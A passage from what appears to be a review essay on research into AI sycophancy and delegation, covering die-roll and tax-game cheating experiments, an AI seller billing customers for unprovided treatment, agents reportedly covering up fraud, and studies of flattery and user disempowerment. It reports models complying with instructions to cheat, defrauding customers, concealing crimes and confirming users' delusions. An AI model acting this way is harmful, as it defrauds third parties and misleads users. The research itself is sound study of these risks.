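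Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that this would mislead even a perfectly rational person who assumed that the examples were a fair sample. Let *p*(*h*) be the probability the person gives to each possible rule *h*. They state one of these rules as their guess, with the same probabilities, and the assistant picks an example that fits it. Averaged over all the guesses and examples that could arise,

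expected *p*(*h*, after the example) = *p*(*h*, before the example)

Each person who keeps receiving examples that fit one guess becomes more and more sure of that guess, but people as a group get no closer to the truth.

The same thing could happen when people ask about one another. Someone who suspects that a colleague dislikes them might ask an assistant what signs to look for. Short emails and missed lunches would fit the suspicion, but they could also mean that the colleague is busy.

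The experiment does not show whether people would have done better without AI, because every group used it. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the group whose guesses the AI confirmed.

Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied how AI models affect political attitudes. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, standard models had no effect on attitudes to four highly polarised issues, while models told to be more or less sycophantic sometimes did. Batista and Griffiths instead emphasise the study's finding that brief conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and raised their opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. The two summaries are compatible if the harm came from the added sycophancy.

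### Why the studies disagree

The studies made different comparisons and measured different things.

| Study | Comparison condition | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | An assistant told to find fault | Stated willingness to repair one's own quarrel | About 0.26 SD lower after flattery |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Choices, mostly for money | Opposite leanings 0.22 SD closer |
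| Maier and colleagues | No advice | Gift to charity | No clear change |
| Babin and Chauhan | Human advice | Play in three games | Less prosocial with AI advice |
| Batista and Griffiths | AI showing random examples | Finding a hidden rule | 5.9% v. 29.5% |

Conlon and Schwardmann found that their ordinary assistant narrowed the gap by 0.22 SD compared with no chat, while a more flattering one widened it by 0.18 SD compared with the ordinary assistant. Without the no-chat group, which the experiments on quarrels lacked, they would have found only that flattery widens the gap.

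Flattery also seems to affect people's confidence more than their choices. After talking to the more flattering assistant, people with opposite leanings were 0.12 SD further apart in their confidence about which side was right than people who had no chat, but their choices had not diverged. In the live chats about quarrels, flattery likewise changed participants' belief that they were right more than their willingness to make amends. The effect on whether they later apologised could have been smaller still.

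The assistants also flattered people in different ways. Conlon and Schwardmann's assistant supported whatever the user was leaning towards, so someone who wanted to apologise would presumably have heard reasons to do so. The flattering assistant in the quarrel experiment treated the user's past conduct as justified, even if the user now regretted it. That gives everyone a reason not to apologise, so it can lower average willingness to apologise without widening the differences between users. Ordinary assistants may flatter in either way, depending on whether the user asks "Should I say sorry?" or "Was I wrong?"

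The nature of the task may matter most. Everyone in the public goods game faced the same rules, and an assistant could work out the same payoffs for all of them, which is why both users in the formula above moved towards 30. But two people who have quarrelled tell different stories, so even an assistant that flattered neither would have no single answer to move them towards.

The law of amplification therefore poorly predicts the effect of advice on a clearly described decision, though it hasn't been tested on quarrels by comparison with a group that had no chat. A defender of the law could also reply that these experiments gave everyone the same tasks, whereas in ordinary life people choose what to ask for, and a generous person and a selfish one may want help with very different things.

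## Whether people are less honest when an assistant acts for them

Someone who delegates a task to an assistant may never have to face the dishonest part of it. For example, a man selling his car can tell an assistant to write whatever advert will get the best price, and the assistant may leave out that the car has been in an accident. The seller has not lied or asked anyone to lie, but if he had only asked for advice, he would have had to leave out the accident himself.

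People often pass up profitable lies because they do not want to think of themselves as dishonest. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) argue that delegation weakens this reluctance in the person who gives the instructions, and that a machine carrying them out has no such reluctance. They tested this in 13 experiments, which had more than 8,000 participants according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

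### Ten rolls of a die

In the first experiments, participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls: 6, 6, 3, 1, 4, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 3. An honest participant earned 35 cents, and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program, not a language model, report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it. One group wrote a rule for each possible roll, so they could cheat only by spelling out a false report. For example, a participant who told the program to report every 1 as a 6 and everything else truthfully would have earned 45 cents. Another group trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes. The last group set a seven-step dial from "maximize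 accuracy" to "maximize profit", so they could cheat without specifying a false number. The program converted the setting into a target between 35 and 60, then altered rolls at random until they added up to it.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| By writing explicit rules | About 75% |
| By choosing training examples | About 50% |
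| By setting a goal on a dial | About 15% |

In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated with each type of program, and their honesty rates were about the same as in the first experiment.

The 15% partly reflects how the researchers defined honesty. Only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest, so if people had set the dial at random, 14% would have counted as honest. But between a third and a half of those who cheated chose the maximum-profit setting, so the choices were not random. The main results also held when the researchers analysed the numbers people reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. The dial clearly increased cheating, although some of the 85% may have wanted only a few extra cents.

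It is less clear why people cheated more. People who gave the assistant examples or goals did not have to state the lie, which could explain their low honesty. That does not explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules, a result the researchers had not expected. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says that people have a moral compass but that delegating to AI makes it easier to ignore. The researchers also asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions, but found no clear pattern.

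### Written instructions and who follows them

People instruct ChatGPT in words, and 390 participants in a later experiment did the same for the die-roll task, writing one set of instructions for a person and one for a language model. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, which is close to the rate for explicit rules and far below the rate for the dial. Participants did not ask the model to cheat significantly more often than they asked the person.

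Setting the dial is more like giving an AI agent a standing target, such as raising a shop's revenue, and letting it decide how to meet it. The most alarming figure therefore does not describe ordinary typed requests, though these can be vague too. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes a participant who told the model to do what it thought was right, then added, "But if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad."

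Humans and machines differed much more in how they responded to instructions to cheat. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and paid them a bonus for complying. When the instructions called for full cheating, 42% of the people complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In a separate test of the cheating instructions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79%.

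The researchers then repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and had to declare their income, with 35% of whatever they declared going to the Red Cross. When instructed to declare nothing, 26% of human agents complied, and GPT-4 complied in 61% of runs. Both declared the full income 35% of the time despite the instructions. The other 39% of human agents compromised by declaring part of it, which GPT-4 did in only 4% of runs.

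The effect on total evasion depends on how often people ask for it. In the tax game, 145 of 1,390 instructions, about 10%, asked the agent to declare nothing. At the rates of compliance observed, GPT-4 would carry out a request for total evasion in about 6% of all cases, compared with about 3% for human agents. Participants also asked for slightly more evasion from the machine. On average, they wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for a human agent. Two percentage points would be a lot of money across a national tax system, but the comparison is with a human agent, and many people fill in their own returns.

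People may also seek out dishonest agents. In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest one when it was a machine.

### Which prohibitions worked

Köbis and colleagues tried three messages to stop the models from cheating. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity. The second said that reporting the die roll inaccurately was a form of dishonesty. The third was a ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They placed each message either in the system prompt or at the end of the participant's instructions.

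All six combinations made GPT-4 mostly honest in the die-roll task. The three newer models were mostly honest only when the ban came at the end of the instructions, and mostly cheated under the other five combinations. The same ban, reworded for income, was also the most effective message in the tax game, though other messages placed after the instructions worked well there for every model except Llama.

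This remedy is hard to use. Someone who wants to cheat won't add the ban to their own request, so the company running the assistant would have to insert it. The company would also need to anticipate each kind of cheating, since a ban on misreporting dice rolls wouldn't prevent false insurance claims. How to word such safeguards is partly a policy question, discussed in a later section.

*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) found that models can recognise breaches of research integrity when asked about them, but do not always refuse to help with them. Presenting a request differently could change the response. Models refused more often when the system prompt gave a general instruction to consider the norms of responsible research before replying. This result is more encouraging than those for general reminders in the die-roll task.

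Agents can also go further than reporting a false number. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models ten times each on one scenario in January 2026 and reported that agents explicitly covered up fraud and violent crime. Neither paper repeats the die-roll or tax experiments, so the compliance rates of 93% and 61% are for GPT-4, which is several generations old. Newer models may refuse more often, but they may also be better at finding dishonest ways to meet a vague goal.

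### Advice to cheat

An assistant can encourage dishonesty without acting on anyone's behalf. Leib and colleagues, who found that only dishonest advice changed behaviour (see the previous section), asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result, which would average 3.5 if everyone were honest. Each extra point reported was worth 50p, but the researchers paid only one participant in ten for their report.

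People who had read no advice reported 3.98 on average, so some were already cheating. Those who had read AI-written advice to cheat reported 4.59, and the share claiming a six rose from 21% to 32%. AI-written advice to be honest left the average at 4.00, although less cheating would have lowered it.

Advice written by people had the same effect. The average was 4.58 after dishonest human advice, and participants could not tell whether a person or an AI had written the advice they read. Telling them that an AI had written the dishonest advice made no difference (4.61), so labels on AI-generated text seem unlikely to prevent this harm.

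The AI in this experiment was GPT-J, a small model that the researchers had trained on advice from people with a financial incentive to persuade others to report a six. Ordinary assistants probably volunteer such advice much less often, so the experiment is better evidence of the effects of bad advice than of how much of it people receive.

Bad advice also gives people an excuse, but a weak one. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior*, judges could spend their own points to fine people who had kept 100 points instead of keeping 60 and giving 40 to a climate charity. They took an average of 13 points from those who had followed selfish advice, compared with 16 from those who had received no advice. People who followed the selfish advice still kept about 87 points, more than the 60 they would have kept by giving to the charity.

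The judges held AI advisers less responsible than human ones, by about two points on a 100-point scale, but this did not affect the fines. The study concerned advice, so people might judge someone more or less harshly if an assistant had carried out the selfish act itself.

### When customers can see the goal

Delegation can also make honesty easier to prove. A garage's customers cannot tell whether their car needs an expensive repair or a cheap one, and they cannot check a mechanic's claim to be honest. If a machine makes the decisions instead, they could in principle read its instructions.

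Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested this in a market with four sellers and four customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the seller could tell which. Solving the problem was worth 10 points to the customer. An expensive treatment cost the seller 6 points and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small problem. Customers could also stay out of the market and keep 1.6 points.

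When Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted for a seller, with instructions to maximise the seller's earnings and no rules against fraud, it gave every customer the cheap treatment but billed them 5 points for the expensive one. Customers with a small problem gained 5 points and those with a big problem lost 5, so the average gain was zero. Fewer customers approached these AI sellers than human sellers, and those who did suffered more fraud.

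In another version, human sellers could delegate to the model and choose its goal. The table shows how much of the maximum possible income each market produced when there were no rules against fraud.

| Sellers | Share of possible income |
|---|---|
| Humans deciding for themselves | 61% |
| AI with a profit goal | 37% |
| Humans who could delegate and choose a goal, hidden from customers | 52% |
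| Humans who could delegate and choose a goal, visible to customers | 74% |

Showing customers the goals of sellers' models mainly changed which sellers they chose. When the goals were hidden, 53% of customers chose a seller whose model maximised the seller's own earnings, perhaps because it set lower prices. When the goals were visible, only 11% did. The share choosing a model that maximised the combined earnings of seller and customer rose from 20% to 58%. Sellers did not know that customers might see which goal they had chosen, so the experiment did not test whether visibility would make sellers choose better goals.

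Even so, a small majority of the sellers who delegated chose a goal that took the customer into account. With the die-roll dial, only about 15% chose full accuracy. Cheating in the market would hurt another participant, while cheating on the die roll cost only the experimenters. The market also offered considerate goals that could still earn the seller money. People who can set a machine's goal do not always choose selfishly, and their choice probably depends a good deal on the options they are given.

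The benefit depends on customers knowing that the stated goal is the real one. The researcher guaranteed this in the experiment, but a real garage could advertise one set of instructions and use another. Erlei notes that without regulation, customers would probably discount such statements because they don't bind the seller. Ordinary legal liability, which required sellers to solve the customer's problem, also worked well. Under it, markets with human sellers and markets with AI sellers both achieved about 84% of the possible income.

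Even honest AI agents might have unwelcome effects in the long run. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people choose AI agents to deal with one another on their behalf. In the model, moral agents increase cooperation at first, but they can then make cooperative preferences rarer among their users and eventually reduce demand for such agents. This possibility follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has observed it.

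### How models behave in economic games

If users leave an assistant to decide for itself, its own tendencies matter. In the dictator game, most models are more generous than people, who give away about 28% of the money on average. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested eight models and found that most usually split the money equally and several often gave away more than half. Qwen was the main exception and kept more for itself.

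Users may not want a model to give away half of their money. The models' choices can also be erratic. Gemini gave away far more when the researchers wrote the currency as "BTC" than when they wrote "Bitcoin". Longer system prompts, including those from DeepSeek and Grok, made several models more generous.

Models that reason step by step before answering tend to cooperate less. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models from four companies, running each model 100 times in a four-player public goods game where each point contributed returned half a point to every player.

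| Company | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96% | 20% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 99% | 93% |

Making GPT-4o reason in several steps, or reconsider its first answer, also cut its cooperation by more than half, so reasoning seems to explain much of the difference between GPT-4o and o1. Groups of four GPT-4o players averaged 3,932 points over ten rounds, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 players. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by contributing less.

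But the results for Claude suggest that reasoning does not always have this effect. The models also date from early 2025, and they played for points that nobody would spend. A reasoning model may treat the game as a puzzle whose textbook answer is to contribute nothing, and it might act differently if a user had told it about a friendship or a long business relationship.

An assistant's generosity in one game does not reliably predict its honesty in another. Erlei gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the role of seller in a simulated market with AI customers. When he stated no goal, it defrauded them about as consistently as when he told it to maximise earnings. He had told it to find a strategy and plan ahead, which may have encouraged the fraud, but many people would give similar instructions when delegating a business task.

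People do not seem to lower their standards when a machine acts for someone. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, paid participants to predict how others would judge different ways of dividing £10. An equal split was the most acceptable choice whether a person made it or a language model made it for them, but participants rated eight of the eleven splits as less appropriate when they came from a model. The difference was larger for selfish splits than for generous ones. Someone who receives a mean offer may therefore find it more offensive when it comes from an assistant, even if the user feels less responsible for it.

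### From cents to tax returns

Cheating for a few cents in experiments is linked to cheating in real life. Köbis and colleagues cite studies in which people who cheated on die rolls were also more likely to dodge fares, misbehave at school or deceive customers. Other studies have found that behaviour in tax games resembles that of real taxpayers. But the people in these studies were acting for themselves, so the evidence does not establish that someone who turns a dial towards profit would let an assistant invent an insurance claim.

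Different stakes could push the result in either direction. Lying on a real tax return can save thousands of dollars, which makes it more tempting, but it can also lead to an audit and a fine. An assistant may also keep a written record of the request, unlike a private conversation with an accountant. Researchers could learn more by comparing the accuracy of tax returns, insurance claims or job applications that people prepared with and without an assistant, but there appears to be no such field evidence.

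The known cases mostly involve businesses. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 over software that recommended rents, alleging an unlawful pricing scheme. The Federal Trade Commission took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool turned vague requests for a review into specific, false claims. The Rytr case more closely resembles the experiments, because users could get a false testimonial without making up its details. Courts have also fined lawyers between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on AI-generated advice, but some of those lawyers may have been careless rather than dishonest.

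People may also be reluctant to delegate the tasks where dishonesty would matter most. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally (2026) found that students gave an AI agent wide freedom on low-stakes tasks but wanted to approve actions that were irreversible and visible to others, such as sending an email. They regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even if they rated the result a success. With a preview, users would see the false number or notice the missing accident, and would have to approve it knowingly.

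After doing the die-roll and tax tasks both themselves and by delegating, 74% of Köbis and colleagues' participants said they would rather do them themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. But a real tax return can take a weekend, far longer than the minute it takes to report ten die rolls. Many people will delegate a return just to save time, without thinking of cheating, and only then have to decide what goal to give the assistant.

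## What weeks of use and real conversations show

Most of the experiments described so far lasted less than an hour. People who use an assistant every day for months may get used to its habits, tire of them or come to rely on them. Two trials from 2026 followed people for several weeks. One varied how much the assistant flattered its users, and the other took away participants' access to assistants. AI companies have also started to publish counts of worrying conversations, which cover far more people than any trial but are much weaker evidence about cause.

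### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 American adults. In the longest, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to four groups. People in three of the groups had 12 conversations over three weeks with GPT-4o, which agreed with them in one group, stayed neutral in another and challenged them in the third. The fourth group had no AI conversations. Participants chose from 16 topics. The researchers built all of these around possibly unwise choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support for such choices could do real harm.

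People with the flattering assistant rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. This difference of 0.20 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

The researchers' explanation is that people had begun to judge their friends against the assistant. Users of the neutral assistant rated other people 0.56 points higher than the AI at understanding them, while users of the flattering one rated other people only 0.13 points higher. In a statistical analysis, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. Lower satisfaction could also have narrowed the gap, since someone whose friends had let them down that week might find an assistant unusually understanding.

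A single conversation had a related effect in another of the studies, in which 592 people discussed a personal problem with an assistant and then predicted how a talk with a friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had used the flattering assistant expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). People who feel this way may confide in friends less but see them just as often, so measuring time spent with others would not detect the change.

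Flattery had a detectable effect on only one of the trial's four main outcomes, which did not include satisfaction with social contact. People were more willing to ask friends and family for advice than to ask the assistant, but this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among those with the flattering assistant. Flattery had no detectable effect on how well people felt others understood them, their intellectual humility or how they rated themselves against the average person.

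The "neutral" assistant was also unlike the one most people use, because a second model stripped any validating language from GPT-4o's ordinary replies. An ordinary assistant probably falls between the two versions, so its effect on satisfaction would probably be smaller than 0.20 SD.

The paper's main results do not compare any assistant with the group that had no AI conversations. That group completed surveys only at the start and end, whereas the other groups also reported on their social lives during the trial. So there is good evidence that a flattering assistant leaves people slightly less satisfied with their social lives than a neutral one does, but not that either leaves them less satisfied than having no assistant. The experiments on quarrels did not settle whether using an assistant is worse than having none either.

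The earlier quarrel experiments compared flattery with criticism. A further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattery with neutrality, in single conversations with 1,099 people. Flattery did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. Some of the effect in the quarrel experiments may therefore have come from the criticism, although the two projects did not measure exactly the same things.

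People also tend to choose flattery when they can. In the last of the five studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each version, without labels, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the flattering one. Only a third would have chosen it at random. Nearly half preferred a version that did not take their side. Those who chose the flattering version mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra flattery slightly reduced people's enjoyment, but their participants were making economic decisions, while people in this study were discussing something personal.

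### Two weeks without an assistant

Surveys have linked frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI for companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. These links are hard to interpret because unhappy people may be more likely to turn to AI. Most people use assistants mainly for purposes other than personal conversation or companionship.

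Zhao and colleagues got around the first problem by paying people to stop using AI assistants. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 306 ChatGPT users to stop for fourteen days and 319 to stop for one day. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants. A browser extension blocked 36 assistants' websites, and the researchers could detect messages sent from participants' ChatGPT accounts on any device. They could have missed someone using a rival assistant on a phone, unless that person admitted it.

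The table shows how the fourteen-day group changed relative to the one-day group.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 (not significant) |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Emotional state and general well-being | No significant difference |

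The estimated fall in loneliness is small and imprecise. The reported *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. The difference in time spent socialising was not significant on average, but it grew over the two weeks, and so did the difference in how many people participants saw each day.

Participants knew which group they were in, and all these outcomes were self-reported. Someone who has given up ChatGPT for a study might pay more attention to their conversations with people, or guess what the researchers hope to hear. But if participants were generally trying to please the researchers, or were happy about the $80 bonus, their answers about mood and well-being should also have improved, and they did not. This makes the social results more credible, although participants could still have guessed that the study was about social contact.

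The people who took part were also unusual. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 users and invited the 1,250 who met their criteria, which included using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and being willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Half of those invited ended up in the study. People who depend on an assistant for their job would probably have refused, and so would people with nobody else to talk to, who might become lonelier after two weeks without an assistant.

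Unequal dropout is a more serious problem. By the end of the intervention, 26% of the one-day group had left the study, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group, which had a much larger bonus to wait for. If the more sociable members of the one-day group were too busy to finish the surveys, those who remained would be lonelier on average, and abstaining would appear more beneficial than it was. The researchers reweighted the data to allow for this and got similar results, but reweighting can correct only for differences they had recorded.

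Two weeks after everyone was free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD, larger than before. This is puzzling if everyday use of assistants causes loneliness. The fourteen-day group reported using AI less than the one-day group, but usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. Participants may have revived friendships that continued without further effort. But only 442 of the 625 participants were still answering by then, 76% of the fourteen-day group and 66% of the one-day group, so dropout may also have contributed.

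It is also unclear how giving up an assistant increases contact with people. Only 7.7% of the fourteen-day group's written comments mentioned asking other people for recipes or ideas instead, which would be the most direct explanation. Other comments described seeking out more conversation in general (18.8%) or having more free time and fewer distractions (9.2%). If free time were the main reason, people who had spent the most time on AI each day should have benefited most, and they did not. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more, perhaps because they had lost more of the habit of asking others. A group that gave up something else, such as online shopping or video games, would help show whether the effect is specific to AI.

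The two trials' findings on time spent with others do not conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues compared people who were all talking to an assistant, so their trial would not have shown an effect of having one. Flattery may affect how people feel about their friends, while access to an assistant affects how often they see them.

Less contact with other people could also mean fewer chances for prosocial behaviour. When someone asks a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet, the colleague gets a chance to help and may ask a favour in return. Asking an assistant instead removes that exchange, even if the advice is excellent and free of flattery. Zhao and colleagues measured contact and support but not how much people helped one another, so this is still a guess.

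### Following advice without lasting benefit

People who act on an assistant's advice may end up better off, which could offset some loss of human contact. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,302 British adults. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

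Of those who had discussed a problem with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. The chatbot also made suggestions to people who had talked about hobbies, and 59.5% of them said they had followed those. Nobody checked what people had done, and some may have said yes without having followed any advice, so the 16-point difference between the groups is better evidence of influence than the 75.6%.

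People did not seem to be more careful when more was at stake. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had acted on the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were more cautious and seldom adopted moral advice from an AI that justified it badly. But Krügel and colleagues found that people followed moral advice just as readily when it came with no argument. A bad argument may put people off more than no argument, because it gives them a reason to doubt the adviser.

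Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice about their problem felt better than those who did not, but this was equally true of suggestions about hobbies. In both groups, the people who followed the advice may have been more motivated to change something in their lives, or more inclined to give positive answers.

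The researchers also found no sign of lasting harm. Between 6% and 8% of participants developed noticeably worse symptoms of anxiety or depression, but the proportion was similar in every group. Reports of people who got worse after talking to an assistant are therefore hard to interpret without a comparison group. The researchers filtered out harmful advice before participants saw it, although fewer than 1% would have received any without the filter.

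Everyone in this trial talked to an AI, so it cannot show whether people would have been better off talking to a friend or to no one. A single conversation with GPT-4o may be too little to change someone's well-being. The trial suggests that people's willingness to act on advice is a poor guide to whether it helps them. It measured only the AI's effect on the user, and a partner who did or didn't receive an apology might have given a different account.

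### When conversations may weaken users' own judgement

Records of real use avoid some of these problems, because nobody pays the users or chooses their topics. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The team, which included Anthropic staff, looked for conversations that could leave users "disempowered", meaning that they end up with false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

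If a woman asks whether her partner is a narcissist and an assistant confidently says yes after hearing only her side, it could distort her beliefs. If she regularly asks it whether she is a good person, she may be letting it make moral judgements for her. If it writes every message in a break-up for her and she sends them unchanged, she may also be letting it decide how she acts.

One model discarded conversations with little bearing on these questions, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a fairly loose test, because rating a severe case as moderate would count as agreement.

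Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, more than any other kind of severe disempowerment potential. This category included making up information as well as confirming delusions. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

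Claude risked distorting users' beliefs mainly by flattering them, and it rarely made things up outright. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. Users usually asked for these judgements and seldom disputed them. In some conversations, Claude labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Critics of flattery worry about quarrels like these, which occur in ordinary use of a current product as well as in experiments.

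The researchers also looked for signs that something had actually gone wrong. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some then ended relationships or confronted people they suspected of plotting against them. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their own values. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message don't always go back and tell the assistant. The classifier could also have mistaken a true belief for a false one, because it couldn't check whether, for example, a colleague really was plotting against the user.

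Disempowerment differs from antisocial behaviour. A man who wants to keep his sister's share of an inheritance, knows all the facts and gets Claude's help would be fully empowered on this definition. The initial screening also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often assistants help people deliberately harm others.

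Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values, probably because many had noticed and regretted it. This supports the worry that user satisfaction is a poor test of good advice. But Anthropic does not train its models on raw ratings alone. The researchers used a standard Anthropic preference model, which scores replies during training, to choose among possible answers to 360 test prompts. Using it did not make disempowering replies much more or less common.

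The problem may have grown over time. In more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and users also disclosed more personal difficulties over the same period. People may also have complained less about simple mistakes as models made fewer of them, which would make emotional conversations a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any single cause.

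### Signs of crisis and delusion

OpenAI counts users as well as messages. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the following estimates for people who use ChatGPT in a given week, some of whom fall into more than one group.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
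| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |

Platformer converted these shares into 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The shares are not comparable with Anthropic's rates, because one person can have dozens of conversations in a week and show a sign of distress in only one.

Rare conditions are also hard to count, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that five in every 10,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that caught four of them and wrongly flagged only three of the other 9,995 would give a rate of 0.07%, but three of its seven flags would be false alarms. A slightly stricter or looser classifier could give a very different total. The estimates also date from October 2025, before several newer models were released and hundreds of millions of users were added.

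Even a perfect count would not show what caused the distress. Some people in crisis turn to an assistant because they are already unwell. It may then make them worse, persuade them to seek help or make no difference, and any of these could produce the same weekly total. A rise could also mean that more people in difficulty trust the assistant enough to tell it. To estimate the assistant's effect, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without it. A company could learn part of this by choosing at random which users receive a safer model first and asking both groups how they are some weeks later.

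Some people say that affirmation has helped them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. People who were isolated or dealing with trauma often sought affirming replies for emotional support. Other users feared that such people were the most likely to become dependent, or described ChatGPT encouraging people to distance themselves from friends who were trying to help. These accounts come from people who chose to post, and the researchers found them by searching for words related to flattery, so they show the range of experiences but not how common each is.

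Another way to isolate the assistant's contribution is to hold the user constant. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* by having a language model play a troubled or conspiratorial user. This simulated user used 14 opening messages to start 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the ChatGPT website and the programmers' interface, 56 in total. Research assistants graded every reply for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

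On the website, GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behaviour. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo and then a fake official denial to go with it. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of flattery per reply. The two models suggested outside help about equally often on the website, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of a conversation, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on, when a real user might need it more.

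The improvement suggests that severe cases depend partly on developers' decisions. It is consistent with OpenAI's own tests, in which clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But the audit's simulated user was not based on records of real people in distress, and its graders agreed only moderately on scores for individual replies. Companies have since released newer models, and the audit did not test the effect of an assistant remembering earlier conversations.

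The results also depended on whether the researchers used the model through the website or the programmers' interface. GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for harmful behaviour through the programmers' interface as on the website, where it suggested outside help about 40 times as often. GPT-5 did slightly worse on the website. Most academic tests of flattery use the programmers' interface, so they may overstate or understate what ordinary users encounter. The results for GPT-5 also changed over time. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results through the programmers' interface with August results from SpiralBench, an automated test that one of them had built. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. By October it was much less common, although the model's name had not changed.

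## Whether individual effects spread, cancel or add up

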